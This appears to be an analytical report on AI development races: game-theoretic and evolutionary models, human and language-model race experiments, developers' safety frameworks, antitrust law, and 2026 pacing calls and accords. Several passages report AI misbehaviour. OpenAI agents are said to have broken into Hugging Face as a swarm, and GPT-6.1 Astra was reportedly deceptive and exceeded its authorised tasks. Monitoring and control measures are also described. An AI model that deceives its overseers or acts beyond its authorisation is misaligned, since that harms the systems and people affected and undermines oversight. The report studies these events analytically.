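The September model has only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for instantly visible stops extends to any number of firms. The last firm still racing would choose to stop, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. This requires every firm to see every stop and to have enough reason to fear the disaster. A single developer that keeps racing can push the leading capability past the threshold for everyone. If it starts behind, the others can reduce the danger by pacing, but only until it catches up. More firms also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of six developers had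 an independent 5% chance a year of setting off a false alarm, cooperation under a grim trigger would have a 26% chance of collapsing in its first year.

In this model, the firms also know the hazard exactly. Suppose they instead think it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.6, which still averages 0.9. Racing is then worth 0.366 instead of 0.345, because a firm gains a lot if the hazard turns out to be low but can lose only its own profits if it turns out to be high. The firms act as if the hazard were known to be 0.73, and pacing fails once the delay exceeds about 0.24 time units instead of 0.61. Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore make firms less careful, even when they agree on the average.

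How the danger changes may matter more than its size. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard stays at its highest level even after everyone stops. A firm then stops only if the proportional profit gain from more capability is no greater than the rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose another unit of capability raises profit by 30% and the hazard by 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.1. The firm stops if the current hazard is 0.1 but keeps racing if it is 0.9, because at 0.9 the firm already expects to lose its business and has little left to protect. In the September model, by contrast, the threshold eventually catches up, so a pause can still make the firm safe.

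In the model, neither firm can affect the speed of safety progress, g, although real developers do much of the research that determines it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the effective hazard needed to sustain pacing would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the level that rules out racing would fall from 1 to 0.4. An effective hazard of 0.45, previously too low to sustain pacing, would then rule out racing. Safety research could therefore make a slower speed worth agreeing to, as well as reduce the risk at a given speed. But each firm would be tempted to free-ride on the other's research. A firm that slowed its capability work would also have more chips for safety research, which would probably make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. Even when g is almost 1, though, racing can remain an equilibrium if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance.

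Finally, the argument assumes that the firms agree about the risk. Suppose firm 1 believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm 2 believes it is 0.4. Firm 2 values a race at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1 then races as well, because its hazard estimate is below the upper cutoff of 1. Firm 1 can't deter firm 2 by threatening to race, because firm 2 prefers a race to pacing. An evaluator that both firms trusted might therefore do more for pacing by testing how dangerous the models are than by checking how fast they improve.

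## Evidence on what competition does to safety effort

Most game-theoretic models of the race assume that developers work out their best moves in advance. In evolutionary game theory, players instead try a strategy and copy others who do better. Han, Pereira and colleagues used this approach in *To regulate or not* (2019) to study when careless AI development would spread. Later experiments put people, and then language models, into races based on their model. The companies' own documents and decisions are more direct evidence but harder to interpret, because much else was changing at the same time.

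### When careless development spreads

In the model, two developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a prize. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips precautions and works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that tie split it. Developers then compare payoffs, and the better another developer has done, the more likely they are to copy it.

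Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins it. An unsafe developer needs fewer rounds to win the same prize, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it if there is no disaster. The table shows average payoffs per round, leaving out the much smaller earnings along the way.

| Chance of disaster | Each if both are safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Each if both are unsafe | What spreads |
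| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50 | 105 | 0 | 52.5 | Unsafe work |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Unsafe work |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Unsafe work |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 | Safe work |

Two unsafe developers earn s(1 − p) times as much as two safe ones. So when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, developers are better off if all of them are safe.

Safe work spreads by imitation only when the risk is much higher. If half the developers are safe, every developer meets each kind equally often. A safe developer then averages 25, while an unsafe one averages 112.5(1 − p), which is higher until p reaches 78%. In general, this threshold is 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between 33% and 78%, all developers would prefer a safe industry, but unsafe work takes over.

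This game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and an assurance game from 67% to 78%. Unsafe work still spreads in the second range because a safe developer gets nothing when it competes with an unsafe one.

Han and colleagues report that adding developers mainly changes the upper limit. The same calculation gives a limit of 88% with three developers and 94% with five, because a safe developer earns nothing unless every rival is safe too. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move don't change the limits when the prize is close, because the rival is already ahead by the time they react.

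When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more than arriving first. In simulations of such races with a 60% risk of disaster, safe developers and those that copied their rivals replaced unsafe ones. In some of these races, developers were more careful than was good for their own earnings.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the range of risk where developers would all be better off being safe but competition favors unsafe development. At a 10% risk of disaster, for example, forcing everyone to be safe would lower the average payoff. But that average includes only developers. If a disaster also harmed the public, requiring safety would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

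Developers in the model can also imitate each other more easily than real ones can. Its simulations use a hundred developers that can all see which approach succeeded. The AI industry has far fewer frontier developers, and none can easily tell whether a rival succeeded because it skipped tests or because it had better researchers.

### People in a two-player race

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han put people into a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and repeatedly chose between Safe, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and immediately earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each round.

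Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. These levels fall below, inside and above the range in which Han's earlier model predicts a conflict between the behaviour that is good for everyone and the behaviour that spreads.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model of this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later reconstructed that model, and the table shows the reconstruction's predictions when imitation is strong and random choices are few.

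| Maximum risk of a setback | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | People's share of Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People were far less sensitive to the risk than the model predicted. In a preregistered comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The evolutionary model could reproduce the rough pattern if players made many more random choices, but the researchers picked those settings to fit the data.

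The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

The rules of the game may explain why a 90% maximum deterred so few people. A player needs to be only half a step ahead to win. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. With a maximum of 60%, the single Unsafe choice would be worth 103, so the two groups had almost the same reason to choose Unsafe once. The danger comes when both players always choose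 Unsafe, because at the 90% maximum they could expect fewer than 7 points each.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

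The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, and those further ahead chose it again more often. The effect of position is also hard to isolate because Unsafe choices move players forward, so reckless players tend to become leaders.

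Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. The experiment therefore shows how people behave during a race, but it can't show how much more careful they would have been without one. A group that played alone, or for a smaller prize, would have been a more direct test. (Han received funding for this research from the Future of Life Institute.)

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported results from seven OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models playing the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

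GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%, but it played differently from people. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk much more than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Small changes to the instructions could matter more than anything in the game. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing a company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Some models may also have misunderstood the game. The researchers checked a small Qwen model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't run the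 same check on the seven models.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in groups of three, four and five, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady rise that Han's model suggests. But the larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

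Position in the race mattered for one of the two models, GPT-5-nano, which chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described it as fond of risk, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, again, reflects reckless players becoming leaders.

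Games like these can show whether a mechanism is possible. If people copy an opponent's recklessness for a £2 prize, managers with much more to lose would plausibly do so too. But the size of the effect in a game is a poor guide to its size in companies. Players saw their opponent's choice after every round, while a developer can't see which tests its rival skipped. Players also had no customers, regulators or worried staff, and their setbacks hurt nobody else.

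We can infer even less about firms from the language-model results, because a sentence in the prompt could change those results so much. The results would be more directly relevant if a company let a model decide when to release its successor.

### What developers say they will do if a rival is careless

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. All three frameworks now include rules that depend on what rivals do. The table compares these rules in OpenAI's April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

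| Developer | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its own requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective |
| Google DeepMind | It counts the rival's model when judging how much risk its own release would add | The remaining risk must still be acceptable |
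| Anthropic | It makes no promise to delay its own model | It says it would "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer |

These rules are permissions. They don't prove that any of the three has weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set the safeguards needed at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. It replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

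The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
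- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there are signs that automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress.

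Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a sensible strategy for an assurance game, because it gives rivals a reason to be careful too. But the promise is fragile, because one reckless developer, or a lack of evidence about what the others are doing, releases Anthropic from it. The promise to use a lead for safety is limited by how short leads have been.

This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself cites competition as the reason. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

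There are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. First, Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it was responding to a race it expected and not to a specific release. Second, a company that wanted fewer constraints for other reasons, such as cost, would find it convenient to blame its rivals. The new policy also added public risk reports and outside reviews of them, so giving up the promise to stop doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic now does less safety work.

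Google DeepMind's rule rests on a different argument. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. If a free model already offers the same help, removing a filter from Gemini adds little harm. The same would be true if the free model came from a university with nothing to sell. The rule is therefore a response to carelessness by other developers, which competition may or may not have caused.

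The argument works less well for a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because one firm's badly behaved model doesn't make another's any safer. Google seems to recognise this. When it decides whether to release a model that could automate AI research, it may accept security against weight theft that matches what others apply to similar models, but its criteria for acceptable behaviour don't mention rivals' models.

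Several developers could also gradually end up with weak safeguards if each considers only the risk its own release would add, because each could correctly conclude that it adds very little. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective guards against this, at least for OpenAI.

Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a collective-action problem in February 2025, meaning that one developer's protections are worth much less if others don't adopt them. Its 2026 framework makes a similar point about safeguards more generally. That revision also tightened some scrutiny by adding a set of lower capability levels, so some models are now examined more closely before they reach the most dangerous levels.

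OpenAI's clause about rivals drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.) OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice, so the future of the clause was unclear.

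### Testing time, staff and computing power

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do. Figures on its safety spending would be better evidence of effort, but few are public.

There is little evidence on testing time. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This fits the theory that developers trade safety for speed under competition, and OpenAI was competing hard at the time. But OpenAI was also using more automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automated tests can cover the same ground faster. Testing time is a poor measure of effort unless we also know what the testers did. According to Fortune, critics also objected that OpenAI's 2025 framework made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

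Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included using 1% of computing power for elicitation, or trying to draw out everything a model can do during tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort an attacker would make. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six.

Both changes look like a company under pressure giving itself more leeway. Anthropic says instead that the three-month schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that fixed methods could become outdated. Both explanations fit the facts. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know how much testing the company did before and after the changes.

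*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety staff, because the company could have moved the researchers to other teams.

The most useful figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. At that rate, monitoring models running on 1,000 chips would require about 200 more chips.

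The fifth is a share of those 1,000 chips, not of all the company's computing power. If those chips were a tenth of the total, monitoring would take up 2% of it. The figure also leaves out the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so it can't be compared with the 25% that the AI Futures Project has proposed as a requirement. Still, monitoring uses chips that OpenAI could have used to train a stronger model, and the company took it on during a close race.

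The public estimates of Anthropic's and Z.ai's spending don't list safety separately. Without several years of such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the share spent on safety fell as competition increased. Even a rising share might not be enough. If a company doubled its safety spending while its models became three times as dangerous, its customers would still face more risk.

### When OpenAI slowed down

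In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accepted delays that a simple account of the race would not predict. It paused training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI gave two reasons. Some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The company also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

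The new rules made it easier to interrupt work. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before the break-in, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools.

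OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. That month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

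OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a developer in a close race will sometimes give up a release for safety, but weaker evidence of how much it would give up. OpenAI already had a leading model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, and customers had to wait only until November for the next version. A company with an outdated product might have decided differently.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident could have brought lawsuits and new rules. Businesses are unlikely to want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. The company's interests therefore conflicted with safety less sharply than they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

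The timing fits poorly with the idea that closer competition steadily reduces safety effort. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when only it and OpenAI had models at the very top. OpenAI slowed down in August and September, after four more developers had come close to the top. Two decisions by two companies can't settle whether competition reduces safety effort, and OpenAI might have done even more without its rivals. But the break-in and the new hacking ability seem to have affected OpenAI's safety effort more than the new competitors did.

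### Whether customers reward safety

Competition could also increase safety effort if customers paid for safety. Anthropic's success is consistent with this, but may have another explanation. Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and had overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue, but it also had the most capable model in mid-July. Customers may have bought Claude because it was better at programming, not because of Anthropic's safety grade.

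Other customers seem to care more about price. American firms on the marketplace OpenRouter have heavily used cheaper Chinese models, although DeepSeek got a failing grade in the same index. Buyers there can switch models easily and probably care about price more than most, so they may not represent the whole market. A fairer test would compare the sales of two models with similar ability and prices but different safety records.

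Customers probably reward safety work more when they are the ones who would be hurt. A business has good reason to pay for a model that won't delete its files or leak its data. It gains much less from tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Competition might therefore increase effort on reliability and reduce effort on preventing catastrophes. The faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, deception and exceeding its authority, were ones a paying customer might well have noticed.

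## Agreements on pace and competition law

OpenAI did not need anyone's consent to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If it had agreed with Anthropic that each would shelve a model, both companies might have broken US competition law, even if the agreement had made the public safer.

Competition law adds to the difficulties of agreeing on pace, some of which don't arise when developers agree on a connection format. A developer gains by secretly breaking a limit on pace, and its rivals may not notice until it sells a stronger model. Developers might still keep to a shared pace if they feared the danger enough and could watch each other closely.

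Rival developers would also have to agree on what pace means. Engineers can check a product against a written connection format, but AI progress has no agreed unit. Rivals could cap the computing power they use for research, set a minimum time between releases, or hold each model back until it passes certain tests. A cap would favour the company with the best researchers, and a minimum time would favour whichever company had just released a model. After the leaders of four developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, Berkowitz was still waiting to see whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

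### What the Sherman Act prohibits

The main US competition statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the section only to unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two independent parties, so a developer that decides alone to slow down doesn't violate it. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what the companies did.

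Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. These *per se* violations include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output to keep prices high. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved it.

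Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court finds that an agreement to slow down made a chatbot worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for a year. Their total loss is $120 million, so the companies owe $360 million, and the subscribers can collect all of it from any one company. Companies and executives can also face criminal charges, although prosecutors normally reserve these for clear-cut cartels.

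### Softer rules for joint research and standards

Congress has reduced the legal risk of some cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $120 million in the example. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

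This helps two developers that want to build a shared test for deception. The protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what the partners research outside the joint venture, so it helps much less with a promise by each lab to slow its own capability research.

Standards bodies can also break the law if members use them to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers from liability. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would need to avoid excluding competitors in a similar way, since the three companies would be writing rules that newcomers might have to follow.

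Companies now have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors. Felstead quotes guidelines from 2000 in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted that "competitors sometimes need to collaborate". The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Anthropic had asked the government that year to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed.

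### Why slowing down together is riskier

Felstead lists ways that labs could collaborate, including a "developmental pause", in which they agree to stop development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Companies compete partly by improving their products, so a court could see an agreement to improve them more slowly as a limit on output.

Such an agreement might also be profitable even if it made nobody safer. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. If every leading developer cut this spending by a quarter, Anthropic would save about $1 billion a year relative to 2025, and no rival would take advantage of the cut to win its customers. A judge would have trouble telling whether the companies had agreed for safety or to save money.

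The US government has challenged an agreement of this general kind before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be delaying the source of the danger rather than a safety improvement, as the carmakers allegedly did, but the legal complaint would be similar, namely that rivals agreed not to compete in developing something better.

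A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement between AI developers to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It held that under the rule of reason a company may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous, which is an argument for Congress. AI developers who said they had to slow down because racing is unsafe would sound much like the engineers.

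Developers could argue that customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common testing rule could help them choose and make them more willing to buy. Courts are also reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright. These arguments are stronger for a rule that every model must pass certain tests than for a limit on how much developers may improve their models each year. The table gives a rough idea of the differences, though no court has ruled on an agreement to pace AI.

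| Agreement | Gain from breaking it alone | How rivals would notice | Likely treatment under section 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common connection format | None, because connections stop working | Immediately | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Exchange of jailbreaks | A little staff time | Perhaps never | Rule of reason, low risk if the firms leave out prices and product plans |
| Common tests before release | An earlier release | Through an auditor | Rule of reason, higher risk if the firms also agree on release dates |
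| Limit on the speed of capability research | A lead over every rival | Perhaps only when a stronger model comes out | Possibly illegal outright, and safety may be a weak defence |

A government can remove most of this risk. If Congress limits the pace of AI development, companies can obey the law without needing an agreement among themselves. Rivals may also lobby for such a law together. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court decided that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint appeals to government, even self-interested ones. This may partly explain why AI executives often ask Washington to slow them down.

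Narrower legal tools also exist. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, officials used it to let rivals coordinate supplies during the pandemic. It would be hard to justify using the Act to slow a technology down.

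### The European rules

European Union law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development as an example of what it prohibits. It allows an exception if an agreement contributes to progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in place. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead also cites, automatically protects many joint research agreements, but competitors usually lose that protection if their combined market share is above 25%, which the leading AI developers could easily exceed.

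In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhausts better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do it. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies hadn't fixed any prices, so the case shows that regulators will punish an agreement about technical development alone. European law applies to agreements that affect European markets, even if all the companies are American.

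### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI proposed a different way out of a race. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

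The promise makes sense in the models of a race because a follower that intends to help the leader has no reason to cut its own safety work to overtake, so the leader can be more careful. A company can also make such a promise alone, without an agreement that section 1 would cover.

OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with another developer would be hard to carry out. OpenAI said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but an agreement in which one large developer stops competing with another is close to what competition law exists to prevent. The companies could merge instead, but regulators could block the merger.

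The promise was still in the charter in November 2025, when Felstead quoted it. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise, and in 2026 the company behaved like an ordinary competitor. When Anthropic had the top-ranked model that summer, OpenAI matched it within two months. OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody was yet close enough to AGI to trigger the promise. But the promise gives rivals little to rely on, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close, safe and well intentioned.

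### The calls of July and September 2026

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on his blog. The signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Amodei also signed, so at least one signatory had the power to set a company's policy.

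Addressing the statement to the US government kept it well within the law. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to go further and hoped that labs would start designing ways to pace themselves before the government got involved. OpenAI was more cautious. In its endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

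On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to pace frontier AI development, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

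He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
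2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

In Amodei's plan, pacing means that developers take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He did not propose to halt training. Pacing in this sense is closer to a common testing rule than to a fixed speed limit, though the second step seems to include both. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

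The other leaders responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This promise was the most concrete result of the day. None of the four leaders gave a date, a speed or a consequence for going too fast.

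### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could hold safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety standards but didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption to work on safety.

They were probably both right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI can test its own models and warn rivals about jailbreaks under existing law. If it agreed with Anthropic and Google on how fast each may improve its models, it would run the risks that the carmakers ran. A narrow waiver that covered only safety talks might not protect that agreement, and Congress would have to exempt the limit on pace itself.

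On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally coordinated to slow AI development and that the slowdown could harm people who pay for AI, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They cited the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence.

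That evidence looks thin. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough on its own. Four executives can independently conclude that a slower pace is wise. The law protects their public calls for government action. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, even though OpenAI had released a new leading model three days before the endorsements and developers kept releasing models in the autumn.

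The subscribers' claim has some basis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, which gave them an opportunity to agree on more. Public statements can also create legal trouble by themselves. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had outlined on a call with investors how the company would price if its only rival cooperated, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude.

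This conflicts with the strategy that models of pacing support. In an assurance game, a developer helps by announcing that it will hold back if its rivals do, because the announcement gives them a reason to trust it. But an antitrust lawyer can see the same announcement as an offer to form a cartel. Even a weak lawsuit may therefore make executives less willing to say what they would do in return for a rival's restraint.

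### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company committed to four layers of control:

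1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
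4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the accord's text.

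The accord doesn't limit speed or commit companies to delaying a model, so a company could meet all four commitments and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Gan found that safety requirements without a speed limit don't stop most of the racing, because developers respond to the added safety by going faster.

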